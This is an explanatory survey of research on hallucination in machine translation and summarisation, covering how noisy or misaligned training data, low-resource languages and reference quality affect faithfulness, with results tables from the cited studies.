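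Many of the most memorised pairs were unusual, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A small collection probably has more sentences that resemble no others in it, and a model would have little way to learn these except by memorising them. However, Raunak and colleagues did not compare collections of different sizes, and they point out that large ones also contain rare sentences.

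In a second experiment, the researchers added 21,000 misaligned pairs, in which the "translation" has nothing to do with the source. These made up about 12% of the enlarged training set. The researchers arranged the pairs in four ways and checked how each model translated the same 21 German sentences.

| Misaligned pairs added | Result on 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, each with a different translation | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory |
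| Different sources sharing 21 repeated translations | 9 hallucinations; 8 outputs copied a training translation exactly |
| 21 repeated sources, each with many different translations | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The model reproduced the wrong translations |

The last two results are unsurprising, because the test sentences were in the training data with wrong translations. The other two are more worrying, because those models had never seen the test sentences. One of these models translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's remark that he had "never experienced a victory like this". From English into German, the same two arrangements caused only 3 and 2 hallucinations. With only 21 sentences, the exact rates are unreliable.

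Scores on the ordinary test set barely changed. The model trained without misaligned pairs scored 33.65 BLEU, and the other four scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who checked only BLEU would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Misaligned pairs can also do more damage when developers use a model to produce extra training text, as they often do when parallel text is scarce. An automatic count found 41 probable hallucinations in the original 160,000 pairs. When a model trained on those pairs translated the same sources again, the count rose to 120. It rose to 688 when the translations came from the model that had learned from 21 repeated wrong translations. The counting method mainly detects identical translations of several different sources, so it misses most oscillatory hallucinations.

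### Hallucination rates in M2M-100

The experiments so far each used one or two language pairs. Guerreiro and colleagues compared languages with different amounts of parallel text, using three sizes of M2M-100. The models translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions (64 in total). One automatic check flagged outputs that the source had influenced little, and another flagged repeated phrases.

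The table gives the average percentage of hallucinations across translation directions, with the median in brackets. It includes SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M-100 model.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource (16 directions) | Mid-resource (38) | High-resource (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2 (2.86) | 0.254 (0.05) | 0.025 (0) |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5 (1.42) | 0.110 (0) | 0.010 (0) |
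| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2 (2.19) | 0.034 (0) | 0 (0) |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35 (0.57) | 0.055 (0.02) | 0.005 (0) |

In high-resource directions, even the small model hallucinated on only about 1 sentence in 4,000. In low-resource directions, it averaged about 1 in 7.

The median hallucination rates are much lower than the averages because a few directions are far worse than the rest. For the largest model, half of the 16 low-resource directions had rates of about 2.2% or less, so the other half must average at least 20% for the overall average to reach 11.2%. A typical low-resource direction was therefore bad but perhaps usable with care, while some were nearly unusable. In translation between languages other than English, the medium model hallucinated on nearly half the sentences from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu, directions with little or no parallel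 text in training.

Hallucinations in mid- and high-resource directions were mostly oscillatory, but in low-resource directions a larger share were detached, and the source had less influence on what the M2M-100 models wrote. This would be expected if a weak link to the source causes hallucinations. The models also hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it, with average rates of 6.2% and 1.8% for the small model. This also fits, since the decoder then has to write in the language it has learned less well, but Guerreiro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

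Some of the hallucinations came straight from the training data. More than 1 in 8 hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and different models produced the same toxic sentences for several unrelated sources. The researchers searched the web text behind the training set and found reference translations that matched these sentences exactly. This looks a lot like the copying that Raunak and colleagues produced on purpose with repeated wrong translations. Larger models did not always produce fewer toxic hallucinations.

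In 18 translation directions, hallucination rates on medical and pandemic-related text were mostly similar to or lower than those on Wikipedia. For the largest model in low-resource directions, the rates were 0.6% and 1.0%. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that 7.5 billion pairs from the web cover so many subjects that few are unfamiliar. Domain shift is probably a much bigger problem for a model trained on one narrow collection.

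The comparison across resource levels is strong evidence that models hallucinate more with low-resource languages, but weaker evidence that the amount of parallel text is the cause. Low-resource languages also differ from high-resource ones in script, grammar and probably how many of their web-collected pairs are misaligned. The comparison did not include the same model trained on different amounts of text in the same language.

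### SMaLL100 and the amount of data

SMaLL100 appears to be evidence against the importance of data. Its average hallucination rate in low-resource directions was roughly a fifth of the largest M2M-100's, although it was trained on at most 100,000 sentence pairs per translation direction and, in total, about 6% as much data as M2M-100.

However, most of the pairs removed by the 100,000 limit came from directions that had millions. Directions with fewer than 100,000 pairs lost nothing, and their share of the training went up. The low-resource directions may therefore have had nearly as much parallel text as before, with less competition from French and Spanish.

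SMaLL100 also has a shallower decoder than M2M-100, with 3 layers instead of 12, while its encoder is as deep as those of the other models. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that a weaker decoder has to depend more on what the encoder passes to it. Their measurements are consistent with this, since the source had a similar influence on SMaLL100's output at every resource level. SMaLL100 was also distilled from a teacher trained on all 7.5 billion pairs, so it benefited indirectly from data it was not trained on itself. But distillation also led it to repeat some of its teacher's toxic hallucinations word for word.

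So a model can hallucinate less after training on much less parallel text overall, at least when it has a good teacher model and the cuts fall mainly on languages with plenty of parallel text. The result doesn't show what would happen if a low-resource language's own data were cut from 100,000 sentence pairs to 10,000. It also doesn't show that SMaLL100 translates better. For the M2M-100 models, fewer hallucinations in a low-resource language went with a higher COMET score, but for SMaLL100 that relationship was weak, and some of its translations stay close to the source but are still poor.

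### A model with 870 patent sentences

A language pair can have plenty of parallel text overall but almost none in one domain. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) created this situation for Chinese–English translation by training on about 4.8 million sentence pairs from law, news and subtitles, and 870 from patents.

One study compared a translation model trained from scratch with MBART, which was pretrained on ordinary text in many languages and then fine-tuned. Both models translated 150 sentences from patents and 100 about COVID-19. Three bilingual annotators marked the words that the source did not support, and a word counted as hallucinated if most of them marked it. Hallucinated words made up 18.1% of the output from the model trained from scratch and 11.1% of the output from MBART.

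These are percentages of words, so they can't be compared with the percentages of sentences above. Most of the errors in the printed examples are small. One translation has a wire corresponding to "the first capital" instead of the first resistor, and another has samples passing "the flow of people" instead of flowing through a channel. Both have roughly the right structure but the wrong technical noun, and nouns were the most common kind of hallucinated word.

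The true gap between the models may be larger, because the researchers left out translations that the annotators could not understand at all, 15 from the model trained from scratch and 3 from MBART. Pretraining probably helped, although MBART is also the bigger model. The study offers limited evidence about small amounts of data because it combines patents with COVID-19 text in one figure and has no model trained on, say, 87,000 patent pairs for comparison.

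Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce the hallucinations without new human translations. They had a model trained on the same data translate 2.9 million Chinese patent sentences, and used its output as additional training pairs. On a larger patent test set, the share of words that their automatic detector flagged as hallucinated fell from 13.7% to 10.0%. When training also ignored the words the detector had flagged in the machine-made translations, the share fell to 6.4%. This last figure may be too low, because the same detector both cleaned the training data and measured the result. BLEU also rose, from 16.1 to 20.3, so the improvement was at least partly real.

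### Large language models in 2026

Large language models learn translation mostly from ordinary text, so a shortage of sentence pairs need not harm them in the same way. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT on source sentences with small planted errors. It hallucinated on only 0.06% of sentences in low-resource languages, less than any of the other models. It also failed in different ways, such as writing in the wrong language, adding text, or replying that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers ran the request again. But the test used only sentences that every model could already translate reasonably well, so it could not show what happens in a language that a model translates poorly.

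In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and five large language models on 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages, including several of this kind. Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, had some of the lowest scores. The language models often hallucinated when translating these two into English, and in many cases they invented every output for the 104 sentences of medical conversation.

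The researchers give examples from these languages and from Nigerian Fulfulde, which did somewhat better. Some are shortened here.

| Source language and model | Meaning of the source | English output |
|---|---|---|
| Kanuri, GPT-5.4 | Extra surveillance must have an end date. | People have ten fingers and ten toes. |
| Kanuri, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Panama requires face masks outdoors. | The Panama Papers revealed how the wealthy hide their assets. |
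| Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o | Since you have a fever | Prepare your mat, we are about to pray. |
| Dinka, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Antiseptic chemicals help soap to kill germs. | If no sick people need help with soap, they should be killed. |

In the Panama example, the model seems to have recognised a single word and written a plausible English sentence around it. Religious themes and old-fashioned phrasing were common in the other hallucinations. Religious texts make up much of the parallel text in many small languages, so these models may be falling back on their training data, as the medical system did when it wrote about renal impairment. That is a guess, since Bansal and colleagues did not investigate the cause and the developers don't say how much Dinka text their models were trained on.

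Four evaluators rated the same 42 Dinka translations by Gemini against the English references. Depending on the evaluator, 38% to 60% had critical errors, which include hallucinations and misleading or dangerous mistranslations. For Lingala, which has more resources, the figure was 7%, and for Hindi at most 2.4%. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Some models refused to translate sentences instead of inventing a translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 62% of the Dinka sentences and 35% of the Kanuri ones. Bansal and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is fair for judging whether a service is usable, but a doctor is better off with no translation than with a false one. Most of the language models tested were smaller or older versions, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

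Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a more general explanation. They tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences for each, and calculated what they call the token activation rate:

$$\mathrm{TAR} = \frac{\text{distinct tokens used to write a sample of the language}}{\text{all tokens in the model's vocabulary}}$$

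For Arabic in one of the Qwen models, the rate is 2,469 divided by 151,669, or 1.6%. The idea is that a language with few tokens of its own probably made up little of the training data. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly every model, and translations involving them had low COMET scores. Across language pairs, the correlation between the rate and COMET was between 0.47 and 0.72 for 14 of the 15 systems, and 0.32 for the other.

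Token activation rate is a rough measure. In BLOOMZ, one of two models with published language shares, English made up 30% of the training data and Portuguese 5%, yet Portuguese had the higher rate. A language's script also affects how many tokens it can use. COMET measures general quality, so the study shows that models translate poorly represented languages worse, but not how many of their errors are hallucinations.

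Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tended to write more steps when the target language had a low rate. Qian and Scherrer interpret this as an attempt to compensate. The extra reasoning seemed to help the smaller Qwen model, whose COMET gains over the version without reasoning were larger for language pairs with more reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). For DeepSeek-V3.2 the correlation was −0.98, so the pairs with the most reasoning gained least or lost most.

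## How a small set of example summaries changes faithfulness

A summarisation model usually has less trouble understanding its source than a translation model does, because the article and the summary are in the same language. Even with no labelled examples, it can be faithful by copying a sentence from the article. The examples mainly teach it how long a summary should be, what to include and how to phrase it.

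Example summaries also teach a model the habits of the people who wrote them. As with the "Thursday" headline, likelihood training rewards a model for adding the kind of unsupported detail that most XSum references contain. If the references are unfaithful, more labels can therefore improve a model's summarising while also teaching it to imitate their faults more closely.

### FactPEGASUS with 0 to 1,000 examples

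Wan and Bansal (2022) studied both effects in *FACTPEGASUS* by varying the number of XSum examples. Their baseline was a small version of PEGASUS, which is pretrained to write sentences missing from a document. This pretraining may already encourage unfaithful output, because the rest of the document may not support the missing sentence. In one of their illustrations, the document is about a fire in Seattle but the missing sentence is about a fire in Denver, so the model has to make up the location.

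FactPEGASUS, their own model, is the same size and differs in four ways:

- In pretraining, the choice of the missing sentence depends partly on FactCC, an automatic checker that judges whether a text supports a sentence.
- In fine-tuning, each article begins with the marker that stood for a missing sentence in pretraining.
- Software corrects the references by replacing or deleting names, dates and numbers that the article lacks. For example, "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta" if the article gives only his surname.
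- Contrastive training shows the model false versions of each reference and teaches it to match the article with the true one. In one false version, Manuel Pellegrini gets Arteta's new coaching job.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 XSum examples for up to 2,000 steps, and separately on the full training set of 204,045 examples. A second checker flagged unsupported words and sentences. In the table, lower is better for flagged words and sentences, and higher is better for FactCC and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is a version of ROUGE that rewards words in the same order as in the reference summary.

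| Model | XSum examples | ROUGE-L | Words flagged (%) | Sentences flagged (%) | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| Baseline | 204,045 | 33.2 | 12.3 | 60.0 | 24.1 |
| New pretraining only | 0 | 24.2 | 7.7 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| New pretraining only | 204,045 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 59.3 | 24.9 |
| FactPEGASUS | 1 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| FactPEGASUS | 10 | 23.4 | 7.7 | 38.9 | 37.8 |
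| FactPEGASUS | 100 | 25.4 | 5.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| FactPEGASUS | 1,000 | 27.0 | 5.7 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| FactPEGASUS | 204,045 | 31.2 | 6.1 | 38.7 | 34.3 |

With no examples, the new pretraining made the model more faithful than the baseline. Full training on the original references then wiped out nearly all of that advantage, and both models ended with about 60% of their sentences flagged. The decline started early. The baseline became less faithful from 10 examples on, and so did the model that had the new pretraining but learned from uncorrected references. (Wan and Bansal give these few-shot scores only as a graph.)

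By contrast, FactPEGASUS's share of flagged sentences fell from 38.9% with no examples to 33.0% with 1,000, then rose to 38.7% with the full set of 204,045. By this measure, the model was most faithful when trained on about 0.5% of the examples. One possible reason is that the corrections to the reference summaries cover only names, dates and numbers. Other unsupported statements remain, and a model has far more chance to learn from them in the full set than in 1,000 examples.

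Most of the benefit came from correcting the references. In the fully trained model with the new pretraining, the corrections alone reduced the share of flagged sentences from 59.3% to 39.0%, while contrastive training alone reduced it only to 57.6%. The deletion method changed 152,716 of the training references, or 75%, which is close to the share that human annotators had found unfaithful.

The baseline needed no labels for much of what they normally teach about the task. With no examples, it scored 13.0 on ROUGE-L without the marker at the start of the article and 23.5 with it. XSum's references are the articles' own opening sentences, so a marker at the start prompts the model to generate the missing sentence.

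The exact scores warrant caution because they come from automatic checkers and single runs. The developers also used FactCC to help choose the pretraining sentences, so a high FactCC score partly shows that the model learned what they selected for. The checkers don't always agree. Full training raised the baseline's share of flagged sentences by 16 points but hardly changed its FactCC score. FactPEGASUS has nearly identical error rates at 0, 1 and 10 examples even though its ROUGE-L scores change, which is odd and may be a mistake in the paper.

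Human ratings support the main comparison, though only for the fully trained models. Three crowd workers judged the summaries of each of 100 articles. On average, they rated 39.7% of the FactPEGASUS summaries as faithful, against 27.3% for the baseline, and found the two about equally informative. Correcting the references can also damage them in ways these ratings may not capture. For example, the software deleted the cyclist Becky James's name from a reference about her winning an Olympic silver medal, leaving a sentence with no subject.

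### When a model learns unsupported content

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, studied how faithfulness changes during a single training run. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum, saved each model at ten points, and used each saved version to summarise 800 articles. Contrary to what they expected, errors on XSum became more common as training went on.

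Both models copied heavily at first. After only 10% of the training, BART copied as little from the articles as the reference summaries do, and PEGASUS reached that level after about 30%. From then on, copying stayed roughly level, but the share of sentences with errors kept growing. BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the same period, so a developer who watched only ROUGE would have seen steady improvement.

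The probabilities the model gives to words in a reference summary help explain this. For an article about a suspect package at a political office in Belfast, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", which is in the article. It took longer to learn "Party", which the article doesn't support, and never gave it as high a probability. When Goyal and colleagues ignored the words with the highest loss in the second half of training, the model made fewer errors and did not copy more. This is fairly strong evidence that the unsupported words in the references were causing errors.

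The published settings imply that each XSum model was trained on roughly 320,000 examples, or about one and a half passes through the data. During the first pass, training for longer therefore also meant training on more labelled data. Wan and Bansal saw a similar decline in a smaller BART model, whose share of flagged sentences rose by 8 points during training, compared with 4.8 points for FactPEGASUS.

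### The same number of labels with more noise

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of reference quality while keeping the number of examples fixed. They called an XSum example noisy if its reference contained a name, place, date or number that wasn't in the article, which gave them about 150,000 noisy examples and 50,000 clean ones. They then trained several models on 50,000 examples each. The first training set was all clean, and each later set replaced more of the clean examples with noisy ones.

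As the share of noisy examples rose, fewer of the names and numbers in the summaries were factual, while ROUGE scores rose. The pattern was similar for BART and PEGASUS. After training on clean examples only, 91.8% of the names and numbers in BART's summaries were factual, compared with 84.8% for PEGASUS. BART's ROUGE-1 score was 40.6 and PEGASUS's was 45.0.

ROUGE favours the noisier models because the test references come from the same dataset and also include details missing from the articles. A model that correctly guesses a missing first name scores higher if the reference includes that name. The model trained only on noisy examples produced 7,358 names and numbers that were absent from the article but probably true, and half of these also appeared in the reference.

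The researchers measured factuality with their own classifier, which was right about 91% of the time on a hand-labelled test set. It accepts true additions, so the decline isn't just due to models adding harmless background. But noisy references may also use less of the article's wording in general, and the experiment didn't control for that.

Models also learned true facts from the references. Cao and colleagues trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail to fill in names missing from summaries. The XSum model gave many true additions a high probability, while the CNN/DailyMail model gave them a very low one, which suggests that they came from XSum's training set. A model trained on only a few hundred examples would have less chance to learn such facts and would have to rely more on what it learned in pretraining.

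Relying on memory goes wrong when the article disagrees with it. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested this by replacing a name throughout an article. In a story about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting Turkey's president, they changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. Most of the models still put Turkey in the summary. (The article also mentioned President Erdogan, so this was not an unreasonable guess.)

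With PEGASUS trained on XSum, such replacements lowered an automatic faithfulness score by 2.4 points. When the researchers first removed training examples with unsupported names, the drop was 1.9 points, so noisy references seem to train a model to rely on memorised information more than on the article. Removing these examples also lowered ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 34.9 and made the summaries slightly less abstractive.

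### Copying and the faithfulness-abstractiveness curve

A model that copies more from the source will usually look more faithful, whatever it has learned about summarising. *FEQA (2020)* reports that factual errors are more common in summary sentences that differ more from the source's wording. The effect doesn't depend on training. *BLooP (2026)* describes a way to nudge prompted language models towards pairs of neighbouring words that occur in the source. Human judges found the nudged summary more faithful in 18% of comparisons and less faithful in 8%, with no difference in the rest.

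This complicates the few-shot results. Models like PEGASUS copy a lot before fine-tuning, and XSum examples teach them to stop. The baseline's decline from 10 examples on could therefore come partly from learning to paraphrase, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since errors on XSum kept rising in longer training runs after copying had levelled off.

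Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to separate the two. It works like this:

1. Measure the coverage of each training reference, which is the percentage of its words that come from the source.
2. Sort the examples by coverage and divide them into four groups.
3. Fine-tune a separate model on each group, with no special effort to make it faithful.
4. Have people judge the summaries, and plot each model's faithfulness against the coverage of its summaries.

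The four points form a curve that gives the faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copying. For a system with coverage $x$ and faithfulness $F$, the comparison that matters is

$$F - C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the height of the curve at $x$. A positive result means that the system is more faithful than its copying alone would explain.

The table applies this to Gigaword headlines. Three crowd workers judged each of 200 headlines per system, and the faithfulness score is the average percentage of workers who found a headline supported. The last two columns come from joining the four points with straight lines.

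| Fine-tuned on | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 0 |
| All examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| All examples, then dropping those with high loss | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |

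The last row shows the method that Kang and Hashimoto proposed for the "Thursday" problem. It raised faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary training, but it also led to more copying, and the result is still slightly below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such gains come mainly from copying, which seems too strong for these figures because the curve rises by only about 0.6 points between the two levels of coverage. The method seems to have mostly repaired a weakness of training on all the data, and to have done no better than choosing examples with more copying.

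The model trained on the third quarter of the data, about 950,000 examples, copied less than the one trained on all 3.8 million, yet people rated it as more faithful. The gap of 3.4 points could be due to chance, since only 200 headlines were rated, but the other 2.85 million labels clearly didn't make the headlines much more faithful.

Ladhak and colleagues got above the curve by choosing among headlines written by all four models. They trained a checker on the human judgements they had already collected, then used the least copied headline that the checker accepted. The chosen headlines had a coverage of 64.6 and a faithfulness score of 84.2, about 2.5 points above the curve. The checker needed judgements of only about 800 headlines, so a small number of labels marking whether summaries are faithful may help more than many extra example summaries.

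Wan and Bansal tested FactPEGASUS on the same Gigaword articles, and it also scored above the curve. But they tested it after full training, on a dataset with much cleaner references than XSum. The improvement between 0 and 1,000 XSum examples has no such control, so some of it could come from a change in how much the model copies.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Prompting a language model to summarize avoids training it to imitate one dataset's reference summaries, but it still relies on human labels, because developers usually fine-tune these models on many kinds of instructions, including requests for summaries.

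In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) made an early comparison of three systems, using 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. The systems were a prompted version of GPT-3; BRIO, a model already fine-tuned on the matching news dataset; and T0, which had learned many tasks from existing datasets. Crowd workers strongly preferred the GPT-3 summaries, although GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L on the standard datasets. Goyal, Li and Durrett also report that GPT-3 avoided the factual errors that fine-tuned models pick up from poor references.

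The workers chose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, so the preferences don't measure faithfulness directly. Copying may again explain part of the result. On BBC articles, 42% of the word pairs in GPT-3's summaries were new, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. On CNN articles, GPT-3's share of new word pairs was slightly higher than BRIO's, so copying can't explain the whole result.

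BRIO also produced obviously broken output for about 30% of the BBC articles. XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, so BRIO's fine-tuning included no complete articles. When the researchers couldn't find a better candidate output, they removed the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often led to factual errors. Some of GPT-3's advantage may therefore be due to XSum being poor training data for summarizing complete articles.

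Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) write in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* that prompted language models have become the usual way to summarise text. They also warn that rewording a prompt can change the results a lot, which makes any single comparison less certain.

Faithfulness also depends on the model. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted four small open models and used GPT-4o to mark anything inconsistent with the source. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one marked passage. SAMSum consists of chat conversations.

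| Prompted model | Parameters | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 64 | 70 | 83 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 22 | 39 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 17 | 25 | 30 |

GPT-4o found errors in a quarter of the XSum summaries written by the best of these models, while annotators had found more than three quarters of XSum's references unfaithful. The two figures come from different judges, and nobody has checked how accurate GPT-4o's marks were, but the gap is very large. Fine-tuning such a model on those references to make it more faithful would make little sense. Huang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on machine-written summaries, starting with ones in which GPT-4o had found no errors.

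The clearest recent comparison is in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to turn notes about a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. It compared the prompted model with a version fine-tuned on instructions that clinicians had written. Two clinicians, who didn't know which system had produced each text, marked the hallucinations independently and then settled their disagreements.

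| | Prompted | Fine-tuned on clinicians' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported conditions | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedures | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medications | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 |
| Contradictions of the source | 8 | 7 |
| All hallucinations | 29 | 57 |
| Average rating for fluency | 4.05 | 4.53 |
| Average rating for consistency with the source | 4.08 | 3.03 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of hallucinations while making the text read better. Contradictions did not increase, so the whole rise came from added content. This is consistent with the model imitating its references. Clinicians who write discharge instructions know the patient and have the full record, so they can mention a drug or scan that isn't in the notes the model receives. A model trained on their instructions would learn to include such details and invent them when the notes don't supply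 them.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Seethakantha and colleagues also trained the model to prefer versions of its own summaries that it had revised with the help of an automatic checker. This training used no human-written references and reduced the count to 15.

GPT-5, which was only prompted, produced 36 hallucinations, more than the much smaller Llama model. But clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries as more relevant, and the hallucination totals don't account for how much each summary covered. A summary that omits most of the medical detail has fewer opportunities for error.

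## Selecting, filtering and machine-generating training examples

Models readily pick up the faults of their references, so the choice of training examples matters. A developer who can't afford many labels can choose carefully which texts people label, discard bad examples afterwards, or have another model write the labels. Most research on these methods reports overall quality, but only some also measures faithfulness.

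### Active learning by diversity

Active learning works in rounds. Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rounds of four steps:

1. Fine-tune a summarisation model on the examples labelled so far.
2. Score each unlabelled text by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Have people summarise the ten texts with the highest scores.
4. Add the new examples to the labelled set and repeat.

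When the algorithm chose a text, the researchers used the reference summary already in the dataset instead of having someone write a new one. The other active-learning experiments on summarisation described below did the same, so their simulated annotations include any mistakes in those references.

The traditional approach is to pick the texts for which the model's output is least certain. One version scores each text as 1 minus the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own summary. This approach often works for simpler tasks such as finding names in text. For summarisation, none of the uncertainty scores that Tsvigun and colleagues tried did better than picking texts at random, and some did worse.

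An example from AESLC, a dataset of emails from the energy company Enron with the subject lines as summaries, suggests why. The uncertainty score picked out a horoscope newsletter with the subject line "These things are beginning to scare me". The model's high uncertainty was justified, since nobody could work out that subject line from the text, but training on a label like this only teaches the model to guess.

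Their own method, in-domain diversity sampling, looks for texts that are typical of the collection but unlike those already labelled. For a text $x$, the score is

$$\lambda\,\bar{s}(x, U) - (1-\lambda)\,\bar{s}(x, L)$$

where $\bar{s}(x, U)$ is the average similarity of $x$ to the unlabelled texts, $\bar{s}(x, L)$ is its average similarity to the labelled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.67$. They measured similarity by comparing vectors from BERT, an older language model, which they had first trained further on the unlabelled texts.

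Suppose most of the emails labelled so far are about gas prices, and three more are still unlabelled. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Email | Similarity to unlabelled | Similarity to labelled | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.67 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another gas price | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Request for a meeting | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
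| Horoscope | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With $\lambda = 0.67$, the meeting request is selected. With $\lambda = 0$, only novelty counts and the horoscope is selected, while $\lambda = 1$ selects another gas price. When the researchers tested these settings, the average ROUGE-1 score was 21.3 for $\lambda = 0$, 26.7 for 0.67 and 25.7 for 1, so avoiding outliers seems to matter more than avoiding repetition.

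Compared with random selection, the method raised BART's ROUGE-1 scores by an average of 10% on the emails, 9% on scientific articles and 2% on how-to articles from WikiHow.

### Consistency and self-training

Tsvigun and colleagues also used an automatic checker called SummaC to measure how consistent the summaries were with their sources. On the emails, the model trained on diverse examples produced the most consistent summaries, and the one trained on uncertain examples produced the least consistent. This fits the horoscope example, since uncertain texts may often have reference summaries that the source doesn't support.

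On WikiHow there was no clear trend, and the uncertainty score that did worst on the emails did slightly better than the others. The email result is also fairly weak evidence, because a typical subject line has about eight tokens and often isn't a sentence, which probably makes it hard for a checker to judge.

The same researchers tried self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They trained a model on the labelled examples and had it summarise the whole unlabelled pool. They then discarded some of the summaries based on the model's confidence in them, and fine-tuned the final model on the rest and the human-written references.

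Self-training improved both ROUGE and SummaC scores on the emails and on Gigaword headlines. Combined with diversity selection, it raised ROUGE on the emails by up to 58% over random selection alone. On WikiHow it lowered ROUGE, even though the researchers had discarded 40% of the machine-written summaries instead of 11%. They attributed the drop to length, because a small model makes more mistakes in a longer text and WikiHow summaries average 77 tokens, compared with fewer than 13 in the other two datasets.

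Training a model on its own summaries adds no new information about the task, so it is a little surprising that this can make the model more consistent. This may be because the model's summaries stay closer to the source than the human-written subject lines do. If so, some of the improvement may just come from copying, which the SummaC scores alone can't rule out.

### Selecting texts that cause hallucinations

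In *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether labelling the texts on which a model hallucinates reduces its hallucinations. Their model first summarises every unlabelled document, and three automatic detectors score the summaries. One detects mainly wrong names and relations, another detects statements linked in the wrong way (such as a flood causing the rain), and the third detects content that isn't in the source.

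Choosing the worst summaries by total score could fill the training set with one kind of error, so the researchers also favoured documents with a different mix of errors from those already labelled.

The researchers added one example at a time and reported their main results after 30. They tested Flan-T5 Small, a small Google model, on CNN/DailyMail articles. When selection accounted for the mix of errors, the average score from the detector for names and relations was 87.5 out of 100. The average was 82.3 when selection ignored the mix, 76.6 with Tsvigun and colleagues' diversity method and 69.8 with random selection. Accounting for the mix also gave a higher ROUGE-L score than random selection, 16.6 compared with 13.8.

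These are large gains for 30 examples, but there are several reasons to doubt their size:

- The detectors that chose the training examples also graded the final summaries. A model could improve on these detectors' particular preferences without becoming much more faithful.
- The third detector measures how closely each word of the summary matches something in the source, so it rewards copying.
- After each round, the researchers went back to the earlier version of the model if the new one did worse on a validation set. These sets had 100 to 250 labelled examples, several times the 30 used for training.

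The experiment also left out the most interesting part of the proposal, in which a person corrects the model's own faulty summary, which would show the model exactly what it got wrong. The simulation instead gave the model the dataset's reference summary, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such references can contain hallucinations themselves. With more labels, up to 100, most of the selection methods performed similarly.

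### Random selection is hard to beat

Later work found that diversity selection is less reliable than the first results suggested. Giouroukis and colleagues compared selection methods on four datasets with three models each. With BART on WikiHow, the diversity method led at first but declined after about 40 to 50 examples and eventually fell below random selection. They plotted the chosen texts and found that many came from a single region of the data.

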